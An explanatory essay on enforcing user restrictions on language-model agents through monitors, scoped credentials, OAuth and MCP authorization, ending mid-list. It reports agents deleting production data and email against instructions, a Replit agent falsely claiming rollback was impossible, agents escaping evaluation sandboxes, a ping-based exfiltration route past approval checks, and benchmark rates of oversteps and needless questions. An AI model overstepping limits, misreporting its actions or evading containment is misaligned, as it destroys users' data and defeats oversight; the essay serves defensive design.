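# Turning a user's written restrictions into enforced permissions for language-model agents

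## From a sentence in the prompt to a permission the model cannot change

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. It can run shell commands, edit files, query databases and send email. Users also give agents restrictions, which are sentences that forbid an action or allow it only under a condition, such as "don't touch production", "ask me before you delete anything" or "only read the calendar". If a restriction stays only in the text that the model reads, whether the agent obeys it depends on how the model interprets it. Someone can instead turn it into a permission, such as a credential that can't access production or a rule that a program checks before each action. A permission holds whatever the model decides, but only for the actions it covers, and users' sentences rarely specify those actions exactly.

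### How an agent runs

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle as it runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user types a request. The program around the model assembles a prompt and sends it to the model, which returns either a closing message or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a directory. The program runs the call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the extended prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a closing message, and a single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

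The program around the model is called the harness. Anthropic says of its coding agent, which works the same way, "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." The harness supplies the file access, the shell, the memory and the loop. The model produces only text, so its request to delete a database has no effect until the harness passes it to a shell, and a check can run before then.

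A restriction written in the prompt makes the forbidden action less likely but does not block it. In Codex, the prompt is a growing list of items, each with a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in falling order of priority) that indicates how much weight its content should carry. "Don't touch production" is added as another user item, and nothing in the loop checks the next tool call against it. The same list also fills up with file contents, web pages and command output, and the model processes everything as one stream of tokens. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, traces prompt injection to this mixture. In prompt injection, the model treats text in a web page or file as an instruction, although no authorised person gave it.

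A written restriction can also be lost or arrive too late. When a conversation nears the limit of what the model can take in, the harness replaces it with a summary, and according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, detailed instructions from early in the session may disappear. A correction that the user types while the agent is working reaches the model only after the current tool calls finish, unless the user presses the escape key to cancel them. Claude Code can restore files it has edited, but it cannot undo changes to a remote database or a deployment. Users can keep lasting instructions from being lost by putting them in a file that the harness loads at the start of every session, but Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes even these files as "context, not enforced configuration".

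How much enforcement matters depends on how much pressure there is to break the rule. *Concordat* (2026) compares a standard and an enforced version of a customer-service agent that had to get an explicit yes from the customer before changing anything. With cooperative customers, neither version broke the rule. Under pressure, the standard version made unconfirmed changes in 29 of 128 runs with Haiku, Anthropic's small model, and in 13 of 50 tasks with OpenAI's gpt-4.1. The enforced version made none, mostly because the harness withheld all write tools until the customer had said yes. Task success did not differ significantly between the versions for either model. Stronger models may well do better. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 20 tasks without a violation, but those customers were cooperative, and the weaker models committed no violations in that condition either.

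In *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026), Baracaldo of IBM Research calls rules that exist only as a request to the model "Pretty Please" enforcement, and traces a coding agent's deletion of a production database to such a rule. The method is appealing partly because any rule can be put in a prompt. For some rules there is no firmer method, because no program can decide, for example, whether an answer flatters the user. But programs have controlled access to databases for decades.

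### Interpreting the sentence

Turning a written restriction into an enforced permission takes three steps. First, a person or a model interprets the restriction and decides which actions it covers. That interpretation then becomes machine-readable rules or a change to the agent's credentials. From then on, a program checks every action before it takes effect.

Suppose a developer tells an agent, "Fix the failing migration on staging. Don't touch production." A migration is a script that changes the structure of a database. Staging is a test copy of a service, and production is the live version that customers use. The agent has a shell, the version-control program git, a command-line tool for the company's cloud provider, and the address of a database. The cloud tool uses one access token that works for the whole account, including both staging and production.

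A colleague would understand the instruction well enough to start work. A program that has to rule on each command needs answers to questions that the developer never raised. "Production" leaves these open:

- Does it mean the live database alone, or also its backups and replicas, and the servers that run the application?
- Does it include the main branch in git, if every push to that branch deploys automatically?
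- What about things that staging and production share, such as a store of passwords or a bucket of uploaded files?
- Which database does the address lead to? Nobody has confirmed that it is the staging one.

"Touch" is even less clear. It surely covers writing and deleting, but it may not cover all reading. The agent might compare the structure of the live database with that of staging, which harms nobody, or copy a table of customers into staging to reproduce the failure, which the developer would probably hate. Even a read-only query can slow the live service if it is heavy enough. The repaired migration is presumably meant to run on production some day, so a strict enough reading of "don't touch" forbids committing the fix the developer asked for. The sentence also gives no end date, so the restriction may lapse when the migration works or stand until the developer lifts it.

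If the user's restriction is misinterpreted at this stage, later steps won't correct the error, because the checker enforces whatever rule it is given. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists this among the open research problems, since a system can enforce a policy (the set of rules in force for an agent) that doesn't capture what the user meant. The problem remains when a language model writes the rules and a program enforces them, as in the research systems Progent and NOMOS, because the rules still depend on the model's interpretation of the user's words.

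### Writing rules and changing credentials

The second step follows the principle of least privilege, which gives a component only the permissions its task needs. Coding agents tend to start with much broader permissions. Anthropic says Claude Code can run any command that the user could. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* uses Android to explain why phone apps are easier to confine. An app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions in advance and show them to the user at installation. An agent gets its task from the conversation. The permissions it needs to repair a migration differ from those it needs to answer a customer's email, and they can change partway through the job.

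The two classic ways to record who may do what are access control lists and capabilities. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines an access control list as a list of the principals that may use a given object, where a principal is any entity to which the system grants permissions. It defines a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder's right to the object named on it.

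An access control list grants access by identity, so it can restrict an agent separately from the developer only if the agent has its own identity. If the agent runs under the developer's account and the developer has access to the production database, the agent does too. Capabilities avoid this problem because they grant access to whichever program holds them, regardless of its identity. The agent gets capabilities for staging and none for production.

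Capabilities are hard to revoke. Removing a name from an access list makes the next request under that name fail, but a copied capability keeps working unless it points to a record that its issuer can delete. Access tokens for cloud services often combine the two approaches, since anyone who has the string can use it but the service can cancel it. The developer's token in the example gives access to the whole account. An agent that can read the token can also pass it to a second agent or print it in a log.

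### Checking every action

Security engineers call the program that does the checking a reference monitor. *Science of Security Historical Perspective* credits the idea to Anderson (1972) and says the monitor must take control at every event the policy concerns, block any event that would violate the policy, and be impossible to subvert.

The first duty is easy to fail without noticing. Codex runs its shell commands in a sandbox, an environment with limited access to files and the network, but Bolin notes that the sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool. Tools that the user connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to outside services, must enforce their own guardrails. In the running example, a harness might inspect every use of the cloud command line but miss a short script that uses the same token to call the provider directly.

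The agent must also be unable to alter the monitor, its rules or its record of what has happened so far. A rules file gives no protection if it sits in a repository the agent may edit. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as a potential attacker of the monitor, much as an operating system has to survive any request from a hostile program. There is reason for this caution, since agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations have escaped their isolation through shared infrastructure and broken into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A monitor designed this way blocks a forbidden action whether it came from an attacker's text, a mistake or a goal of the model's own.

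When the rules do not settle whether an action is allowed, the checker should refuse it. A missing permission stops the agent from doing something it should, so the user soon finds out, whereas a missing prohibition lets an action through and may go unnoticed for a long time in ordinary use. According to Anthropic, Claude Code asks the user about shell commands it cannot fully parse, and always asks about commands longer than 10,000 characters. This is weaker than refusing, because the user can approve a command without understanding it.

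### Over-blocking and under-blocking

F is the set of actions the user forbade, and B is the set the checker blocked. Under-blocking is F minus B, the forbidden actions that went through. Over-blocking is B minus F, the actions the checker stopped although the user would have allowed them. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) call a checker sound if it blocks everything forbidden, permissive if it passes everything permitted, and exact if it does both.

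Say the agent in the example attempts 40 actions, and the developer, looking over the log afterwards, would have forbidden five:

- a change to a table in a database named `prod-db`
- a restart of the server `prod-web-1`
- the deletion of a storage bucket named `prod-uploads`
- a push to the main branch, which deploys automatically
- a write to the live database through a bare numeric address

A hastily written rule that blocks every command containing the letters "prod" catches the first three and misses the other two. It also blocks harmless commands, such as a search of the configuration files for the word "production", an edit to `products.sql`, and a package installation with the flag `--production`.

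| Rule | Blocked (B) | Under-blocking (F minus B) | Over-blocking (B minus F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse nothing | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Refuse commands containing "prod" | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Refuse everything | 40 | 0 | 35 |

The hasty rule classifies 35 of 40 actions correctly but lets through two of the five it should have blocked. A single accuracy figure does not distinguish between wrongly blocking a search, which wastes a minute, and wrongly allowing a write to the live database, which may be impossible to reverse.

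F also depends on how the rule is interpreted. Suppose four of the other actions were read-only queries to the live database through the same numeric address. If "touch" includes reading, F grows from five actions to nine, and under-blocking grows from two to six. Anyone can count B from a log, but counting F requires deciding what the developer meant, and careful researchers can disagree about that.

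Checking the final state is not enough either. In one of the pressure runs in *Concordat*, the standard agent made an unconfirmed change in 13 tasks, and the benchmark gave full marks to 8 of them because the database finished in the expected state. The final state doesn't show whether the user consented, so detecting missing consent requires a record of the actions.

### What a monitor can enforce

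Some restrictions are beyond any checker of this kind, however careful the interpretation. The classic result is in Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), which considers mechanisms that watch a program's steps as they happen and stop the program when it is about to break the policy. Such a monitor can base its decision only on the steps so far and the next one, not on what the program will do later or might have done instead.

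From this Schneider derives what an enforceable policy must look like. The monitor has to be able to judge each execution by itself, without comparing it with others. If it rejects a beginning, it must reject every continuation of that beginning, because the program might stop at any moment and leave the bad beginning as the whole story. And every violation has to show up after a finite number of steps. Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens. In symbols, if $\Gamma$ is the set of acceptable executions, $\sigma$ an execution and $\sigma[..i]$ its first $i$ steps, then

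$$\sigma \notin \Gamma \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\ \forall \tau:\ \sigma[..i]\,\tau \notin \Gamma$$

In words, every unacceptable execution contains a point after which no continuation $\tau$ can make it acceptable. For "never delete a backup", that point is the first deletion. For "no X before Y", it is the first X that happens before Y. "Eventually do Z" has no such point, because the agent could still do Z next, however long it has waited.

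In Schneider's example, a seller has taken a customer's money. A monitor can block every action by the seller except delivering the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because the seller may stop acting.

Many instructions to agents are of the "eventually" kind, and "run the tests" is a common one. A monitor cannot enforce it as it stands. It can enforce a close relative: no commit until the tests have passed. (A commit records a change in git.) The monitor needs only two states and begins in "untested":

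| State | The agent tries to | The monitor |
|---|---|---|
| untested | read or edit files | allows it, stays in "untested" |
| untested | run the tests | allows it, moves to "tested" if they pass |
| untested | commit | refuses |
| tested | edit a file | allows it, returns to "untested" |
| tested | commit | allows it |

Schneider calls such a device a security automaton, and his first example has the same form, forbidding a program to send messages after it has read a file. Someone had to decide what the fourth row should be, because the sentence "run the tests" does not specify whether an edit cancels an earlier pass. The converted rule also requires less than the original, since an agent that never runs the tests and never commits still complies with it. A harness can get closer to the original by running the tests itself whenever the agent tries to commit. Amer and colleagues note that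 monitors that can insert or suppress actions enforce a larger class of policies than those that can only stop a program.

A deadline can help a monitor enforce an instruction if it limits the agent's steps rather than elapsed time. "Keep me informed" sets no point at which the agent has clearly failed. "No more than 20 tool calls without a report" does, and the monitor can block the twenty-first call. "A report every ten minutes" also does, but the monitor can't prevent the failure, because ten minutes will pass whether or not the agent is running. Schneider makes the same distinction between limits in steps and limits in seconds.

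Monitors cannot enforce secrecy itself, for a different reason. Whether one value reveals another depends on what the program would have done with other inputs, which a single execution does not show. Monitors can enforce only a stricter substitute, such as the rule against sending anything after reading a file. That rule prevents the leak, but by design it also blocks many messages that would have leaked nothing.

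Even for a proper safety property, the guarantee holds only if the list of actions it relies on is complete. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and that the definition of "send" has to include them all. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how Claude Code once asked for approval before running many shell commands that could send data to unknown domains, but let `ping` run without approval. `ping` looks up the address of the machine it contacts, so an injected instruction could leak a stolen password by putting it in the name to look up.

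How reliable a check can be depends partly on where it is made. Suppose the agent in the running example writes a script, `fix.py`, and asks to run it. Amer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide from the text of an arbitrary program whether it will ever perform a harmful action, so a checker that reads scripts in advance must sometimes block a harmless script or allow a harmful one. They also prove that an exact monitor exists when the violation is itself an action, provided that someone has specified the harmful actions and that the monitor sees every action and can stop it. A monitor that checks each network connection the script tries to open can meet these conditions once someone has listed the addresses that belong to production.

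## Replit, OpenClaw and PocketOS: restrictions that existed only as text

Between July 2025 and April 2026, three agents deleted data despite written instructions that should have prevented it. Replit's coding agent wiped a live database during a code freeze. An OpenClaw agent deleted more than 200 emails from an inbox that its owner had asked it only to review. A Cursor agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small software company, along with its backups. Each agent's access allowed the deletion, and no program checked the action against the instruction first.

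Most of what is publicly known comes from the users, who posted the agents' explanations. These "confessions" are not evidence of cause, because a model asked to explain an earlier action writes a plausible answer from the conversation so far, which by then includes the rules, the damage and an angry question. Server records and company statements are better evidence, but they usually show only what happened, not why.

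### Replit and the code freeze

Replit lets people build and host an application by describing it to an agent in a chat window. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, was using it to build an application. He had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent was to change nothing without his permission. The agent worked on the development version of the application but could also write to the live database, and it deleted the data there during the freeze.

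Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on X that an agent working in development had deleted production data. eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After 'Guessing Instead Of Verifying'*, which recalls the case, quotes him as calling the deletion "unacceptable".

The details are less certain. In screenshots that Lemkin posted, the agent wrote that the records of about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies were lost, and that it had panicked when it saw empty query results. It also told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the data, but he tried one and it worked. Since the claim that was easiest to test was false, there is little reason to trust the agent's claim that it panicked.

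A separate development database with its own credential would have prevented the deletion. Replit did not provide one automatically at the time, but began rolling out this feature within days of the incident. The freeze was also enforceable in principle. "Change nothing" is a safety property in Schneider's sense, and a read-only database account would have prevented the agent from changing the database. But Replit's service managed the credentials, and Lemkin complained that he had no way to enforce a freeze. Masad also promised a mode in which the agent could only plan and chat.

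### Summer Yue's inbox

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and direct through a messaging app. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, used it to sort email. According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), Yue told the agent to check her inbox and "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to."

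Gizmodo reported that the agent ran on a Mac Mini with access to the inbox. The screenshots that Willison (2026) describes show it running shell commands against Gmail. One command, labelled "nuclear option" in a comment, was meant to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep. Yue sent messages asking what it was doing, but the agent did not stop. She ran to the computer and, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, killed the processes.

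TechBriefly reported that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, which fits better than Gizmodo's claim that it deleted her entire inbox, because the command spared newer mail and the keep list. She may have been able to recover the emails, since Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days.

Windows Central attributes the deletion to context compaction, saying that the summary that replaced the long conversation no longer contained Yue's instruction. The explanation comes from Yue herself, who wrote on X that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox, which makes the explanation plausible. Confirming it would require the agent's log, including the summary, but the news reports rely on Yue's posts.

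When Yue asked afterwards whether the agent remembered her instruction, it replied that it did and that it had violated it. This reply conflicts with the compaction theory but doesn't refute it, because her question restated the instruction, and the model could have written the same reply even if compaction had removed the original.

Whatever the cause, the agent could delete mail only because its credential allowed it to. Google already offered a read-only permission for Gmail, and the agent only needed to read mail to make suggestions. With that permission, Yue would have had to delete the messages herself or grant a second permission after approving the list. A harness that held every delete command until she confirmed it would have avoided this inconvenience. In the screenshots, the agent offered to record a "hard rule" about approval in its memory file, but that rule would also have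 been only text for the model to interpret.

### PocketOS and the Railway token

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for bookings and customer records. On 24 April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, took nine seconds to delete the company's production database at Railway, its cloud provider. The founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in staging when it hit a credential mismatch. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and sent Railway a single request to delete a volume, the disk that holds a service's data.

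In its reply to Crane afterwards, the agent quoted two standing rules. The first was never to guess, which is too vague for any program to check. The second forbade "destructive/irreversible git commands", such as a forced push, unless the user explicitly asked for them. The deletion was a request to a cloud provider, not a git command, so a program that enforced the second rule exactly as written would have allowed it. A competent colleague would have applied the rule to databases too, without being asked.

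In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms the request and says the token had account scope, the broadest kind. Crane had created it only to add and remove custom domains. According to Crane, Railway also kept its ordinary volume backups on the volume itself, so they disappeared too. PocketOS went back to a three-month-old copy, and Crane spent the next day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

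Reports of the incident disagree on three points:

- **The task.** Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, writes that PocketOS was using the agent on live infrastructure. Crane says staging, and Techzine repeats this. Crane is the only first-hand source on the task, so staging is the better-supported version. In practice the difference was small, because an agent that could read that token had access to production whatever its task.
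- **The token.** Crane says that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. He is wrong about environments. Railway's *Public API Reference*, in a copy from January 2026, already describes project tokens that work in only one environment. He is largely right about operations, since Railway's *Public API* still lists no dashboard token that is limited to, say, managing domains. A later retelling, Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, has the agent using a key for Amazon's cloud, but Crane and Railway both published the same command, and it went to Railway.
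- **The data.** Jacobs and Techzine describe a permanent gap of about three months. Railway has since recovered the data from separate disaster backups. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's message of 27 April announcing it, and says the restoration was apparently complete.

Railway offered tokens limited to staging, and one would have stopped the deletion. But it might not have suited the job Crane had in mind. If the domains belonged to the live service, the token had to work in production, and only a limit by operation could have let it change a domain but not delete a disk. Either way, Crane could certainly have kept the token out of any file the agent could read.

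Railway's dashboard kept deleted volumes recoverable for 48 hours. That delay would have made the deletion harmless, but it didn't apply to requests through the API, which took effect at once. Railway has since extended the delay to API requests and to backups, and has promised to make the choice of token scope clearer. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

As Landymore notes, Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's explanation. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had violated every principle it was given. Railway's account is evidence for the request, the token's scope and the deletion. It is reasonable to suppose the agent guessed, but the only evidence for this is what it wrote afterwards. Abdelwahab also writes that the agent saw deletion as a step towards fixing something else, but a record of the request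 can't show whether it did.

### How often agents overstep

Three incidents that made the news are weak evidence of how often such failures happen. The most direct measurement comes from *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which collects 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded what its user had authorised and turns them into a test called AuthorizationBench. The cases come from news reports, online forums, research papers and legal and policy documents.

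Each task has what Zhang and colleagues call an authorization contract:

$$\mathcal{A} = (I, \mathcal{C}, \mathcal{O})$$

$I$ is the user's instruction, $\mathcal{C}$ is a list of criteria for completing the task, and $\mathcal{O}$ is a list of actions outside the authorisation. A run counts as complete if it meets at least one criterion in $\mathcal{C}$, and as a violation if it includes at least one action in $\mathcal{O}$. The two judgments are independent. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. An agent found the right fix but, on the way, posted a reply containing sensitive code through the user's account, so the run was both complete and a violation.

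The agent receives only the instruction. The list $\mathcal{O}$ resembles the set F of forbidden actions from the running example, but it covers only the overstep known from the original case, so other violations are not counted.

The researchers derived another 242 tasks from the 44 originals by changing one feature at a time, such as the setting, the harm that the forbidden action would do, or the pressure on the agent. Most of the pressures are ordinary, such as an old instruction that still seems to apply or a permitted route that takes more steps than a forbidden shortcut. In one that closely matches Yue's explanation, a large amount of material causes the agent to lose an early detail that set the limits of the task.

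No access control blocks the forbidden action, but every task can be completed without it. A simulated user answers the agent's questions and refuses any forbidden proposal. The researchers ran the 286 tasks once in each of 24 configurations (four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three harnesses), for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness.

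Among completed runs, 19.1% contained a violation, almost exactly the overall rate, so finishing the task did not indicate that an agent had stayed within bounds. Violation rates varied somewhat by harness. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in about 14% of runs in two harnesses and 18.9% in the third.

| Comparison | First rate | Second rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low or high reasoning effort | 19.3% | 19.1% | Not significant |
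| Forbidden action directly harmful or not | 17.9% | 20.8% | Not significant |
| Malicious injection or benign pressure | 17.6% | 23.5% | Significant (p = 0.002) |
| Agent asked the user before finishing or did not | 14.0% | 21.6% | Significant (p < 0.001), but not shown to be causal |

The comparison between injection and benign pressure rests on 87 pairs of tasks that differ in the kind of pressure. A filter that removes malicious text from web pages and emails would not prevent the more frequent failures, those under benign pressure, whereas withholding the permission blocks both kinds. No attacker was reported in any of the three incidents. Discouragingly, only Gemini 3.8 Flash overstepped significantly less often when the action was harmful, for example when it would cost money or destroy data.

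The last comparison is weaker evidence because the researchers did not assign agents to ask. Agents that ask may differ in other ways, or may get tasks where the limits are easier to notice. The association remained after adjusting for model, harness, effort and domain, but Zhang and colleagues say that studies with real users are needed before making any causal claim.

Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authorisation in one, but this 19.2% rate holds only for tasks like theirs. Each task is based on a case in which an agent had already overstepped, and includes a pressure chosen to make that happen again. Many ordinary tasks have no such pressure, so the everyday rate should be lower. On the other hand, the runs lasted at most about five minutes and 35 turns, so they leave out failures that develop over long sessions. The scoring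 seems reliable enough, since a human annotator agreed with the judging model on 97 of 100 sampled runs.

### Asking too often and too rarely

An agent could avoid every violation in AuthorizationBench by asking the user before each step, but it would be of little use. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) measures both unauthorized actions and unnecessary questions. Each of its 156 short scenarios gives a model an instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. In one example, the user says "Clean up generated files in my Downloads folder." Moving a generated thumbnail to the trash follows naturally from that instruction, but the model may need to ask before deleting it permanently.

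Three computer-science students labelled the scenarios, and Pochampally compared ten models with their majority view. Models held back in 19.4% to 29.0% of the cases where the students would have let them act. This corresponds to over-blocking, although it includes refusals and requests for information as well as needless requests for permission. The opposite error varied far more, with models acting in 20.2% to 58.8% of the cases where the students would have held back. The students agreed only moderately with one another, so some of these "errors" are differences in judgment.

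A bad policy can also get a high agreement score. After looking at the scenarios, Pochampally wrote a three-line keyword rule that asks for permission when it finds certain risky words. It agreed with the students more often than eight of the ten models did. But in 48 pairs of scenarios that differed in one relevant feature, such as whether the user had requested the action or could undo it, the rule changed its answer in only 9. The models changed theirs in about half to two-thirds. Like the block on "prod" in the running example, the rule matches words and ignores what the action does.

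All those figures describe how models judged an action they were shown. When the models carried out 48 of the same scenarios with tools, every model asked less often. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask permission in 47.5% of its judgments but ended only 4.2% of its tool-use runs with a question. The cause is unknown because several things differed between the two settings, including whether the model saw the proposed action. Still, a model that chooses to ask when judging an action may not ask when carrying out the task.

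Asking the user also helps only if the answer resolves the agent's question. Pochampally replied to the agents' questions with a fixed "yes, go ahead". When the agent had simply asked for permission, it then called the tool in 117 of 120 cases. When it had asked about timing, it did so in only a third of cases, because "yes" doesn't answer a question about when to act. An approval prompt therefore has to name one specific action that the user can accept or reject.

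Models did much better when the rule was explicit. Three models given a written policy that covered the case chose correctly between acting and asking 97.3% to 100% of the time, and all six of their errors were unnecessary questions. This suggests that much of the trouble comes from interpreting vague instructions, and that it is worth stating a restriction precisely even if it stays in the prompt. But these were short tests with the policy in view and little pressure to break it. Lemkin's freeze and Yue's "don't action until I tell you to" were also fairly explicit, and the agents broke them during long tasks with live credentials.

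## OAuth scopes and the Model Context Protocol: restricting what the agent's credentials can do

In all three incidents, the agent could use a credential that allowed the deletion. The strongest way to enforce a user's restriction is to give the agent only credentials that do not allow the forbidden action. The service then rejects the request on its own servers, where the agent cannot edit the check, whether the request comes from the expected tool or from a script the agent has just written.

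This works only if it covers every credential within the agent's reach. Let $R$ be the set of credentials that the agent can use, and $M(c)$ the set of operations that credential $c$ authorises. The agent can then directly perform

$$A = \bigcup_{c \in R} M(c)$$

and the credentials enforce a restriction only if $A$ contains none of the forbidden actions. PocketOS's over-broad token belonged to $R$ because the agent could read the file it was in, although nobody had meant the agent to use it.

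### An OAuth grant, step by step

Many online services issue limited credentials through OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program access to an account without revealing the password. The program that wants access is the client, which here is the harness or a part of it. An authorization server issues the tokens, and a resource server holds the data. If an agent needs to read someone's Gmail, the grant runs like this:

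1. The client opens a page at Google's authorization server in the user's browser. The request identifies the client and lists the scopes it wants, in this case `gmail.readonly`. A scope is a named permission that covers a set of operations chosen by the service's developers.
2. The user logs in, reads a description of the scope, and approves or declines.
3. The authorization server sends a short-lived code back through the browser. The client exchanges the code for an access token, using a secret from step 1 to prove that it started the exchange.
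4. The client attaches the token to each request. Gmail checks that the token is valid and that its scopes cover the operation. It returns a list of messages, but refuses to move one to the trash.

With this token, Gmail would have refused the deletions in Yue's inbox at step 4.

The user's restriction has to be settled at step 2, where the user has little control. The client chooses the scopes, and the user can often only accept them or give up on the task. *Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025), a paper on communication between agents, cites a finding that 18.5% of OAuth deployments on the web request scopes they do not need.

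### How MCP uses OAuth

Many agents reach outside services through MCP servers, programs that offer a service's functions as tools. Under the current rules, in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), authorization is optional, but remote servers that support it should use OAuth.

A client finds out which scopes it needs by sending a request without a token. The server returns a 401 error with the address of a metadata document, which identifies the authorization server. The error should also list the scopes the request needs, such as `files:read`, and the client should ask for those. If the error lists none, the client should ask for every scope the metadata lists as supported. That list is supposed to contain only the scopes needed for basic use, but if a developer puts every scope in it, clients will request them all.

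MCP also ties each token to one server. The client must include the server's address in both its authorization request and its token request. The server must not accept or forward tokens issued for other servers. So if a malicious calendar server tries to reuse its token at a database server that follows these rules, the database server will reject it.

An agent may need more permissions partway through a session. If its token does not cover an operation, the server should return a 403 error listing the required scopes, and the client should normally ask the user for consent again. The new request should combine those scopes with the ones the client requested earlier. This spares the user from approving the same scopes repeatedly, but an agent that needed write access once can then keep it for the rest of the session. *CreepScope* (2026), which measures the authority that agents retain after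 using it, distinguishes authorising each call from keeping permissions minimal over time.

WorkOS, a company that sells login software, gives the example of an agent that calls `delete_production_database` with an `admin:write` scope that the user granted three hours earlier. The token is valid and the scope is sufficient, so the deletion proceeds. MCP has no standard way for the server to require fresh confirmation from a person first. The procedure for adding scopes also doesn't account for earlier restrictions. If the user said "read only" at the start, a later request for write access brings up another consent page, which a tired user may approve. The harness has to block that request to enforce the original restriction.

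MCP servers that run on the user's own machine and communicate through standard input and output should not use this OAuth procedure. They take their credentials from the environment, such as an API key stored in an environment variable. Nobody sees a consent page, and the key has the permissions it was created with. If the agent's shell runs under the same account, the agent may be able to read the key and call the service directly, bypassing the MCP server and any limits in its tools.

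MCP tools can also carry labels that hint at what they do, such as `readOnlyHint` for a tool that changes nothing and `destructiveHint` for one that may delete or overwrite data. A server can label a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway, so clients must not rely on labels from servers they don't trust (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026). If a tool has no labels, the client should assume that it can write and may be destructive. An accurate label helps the client decide when to ask the user for confirmation, but it doesn't remove any permission. If the agent's credential has a read-only scope, the service refuses writes even when the tool's label is wrong.

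### Narrowing and revoking a token

An agent may hand part of its work to a sub-agent, which usually needs fewer permissions. An ordinary OAuth client has to ask the authorization server for a narrower token. Macaroons, a token format that Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, let the holder narrow a token without contacting anyone.

The service starts with a secret key $k$ and an identifier for the token. It computes a tag with HMAC, a function that combines a key and a message into a short string. Nobody can feasibly compute the string without the key or work backwards from it to the key. Each added restriction, called a caveat, produces a new tag, with the previous tag as the key:

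$$t_0 = \mathrm{HMAC}(k, \text{identifier}), \qquad t_i = \mathrm{HMAC}(t_{i-1}, \text{caveat}_i)$$

The token consists of the identifier, the caveats and the last tag. Suppose an agent's token has the caveat "staging only". The agent can add "read only" and "expires at 15:00", compute the new tags and pass the result to a sub-agent. The sub-agent can add more caveats, but it can't remove one without an earlier tag, which it doesn't have. When the sub-agent makes a request, the service recomputes the chain from $k$, then checks that the final tag matches and that every caveat holds.

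The parent agent still has the wider token, so the sub-agent must not be able to read the parent's files or memory. The service must also support the caveats, and most OAuth services do not accept macaroons. *Improving Google A2A Protocol* describes a design by Cao and colleagues that extends OAuth in a similar way, letting client applications attach small programs that restrict what a token may do.

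Narrowing ensures that a sub-agent gets no more permissions than its parent had, but someone still has to choose which to pass on. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that a model may make that choice. In CapScope, a coding-agent harness described in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), the parent agent proposes permissions for each sub-agent, but the host program sets a ceiling for the whole task. The host sets this ceiling before the agent reads any repository text or tool output, so an instruction hidden in a file cannot raise it.

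Users may also want to revoke a permission, and how quickly this takes effect depends on the kind of token. Some tokens are random strings that the service looks up at each request, so deleting the record makes the next request fail. Others contain their own scopes and expiry time, signed by the issuer, so the service can check them without a lookup. If a user revokes one of these self-contained tokens 5 minutes into its 60-minute life, it can work for 55 more minutes unless the service checks a revocation list. If the service updates its copy of the list every $c$ minutes, the delay is at most $c$ minutes or the token's remaining life, whichever is shorter.

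Issuing five-minute tokens would limit the delay to five minutes, but the client would have to renew them twelve times an hour. Many OAuth clients also have a refresh token, which they use to obtain new access tokens, so the user has to revoke that too. Database connections can cause a similar problem. In the PostgreSQL database system, barring an account from logging in does not close its open connections.

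Delegation complicates revocation further. VERA, one of the systems in the survey, lets an agent shared by several parties keep its access as long as one independent chain of authorisation remains valid. This prevents one user from accidentally cutting off another's agent, but stopping the agent completely means revoking every chain.

Revoking an agent's token suits a user who changes their mind between tasks, but it is a poor way to stop damage during a task. The agent at PocketOS deleted the database in nine seconds, and revoking its token afterwards would not have restored the data.

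### "Don't touch production" as a set of credentials

In the running example, the agent starts with a cloud token for the whole account, a database address that nobody has identified, and the ability to push code with git. The developer can convert the restriction in three steps:

- Create a separate cloud identity for the agent with access only to staging, and issue a token for it.
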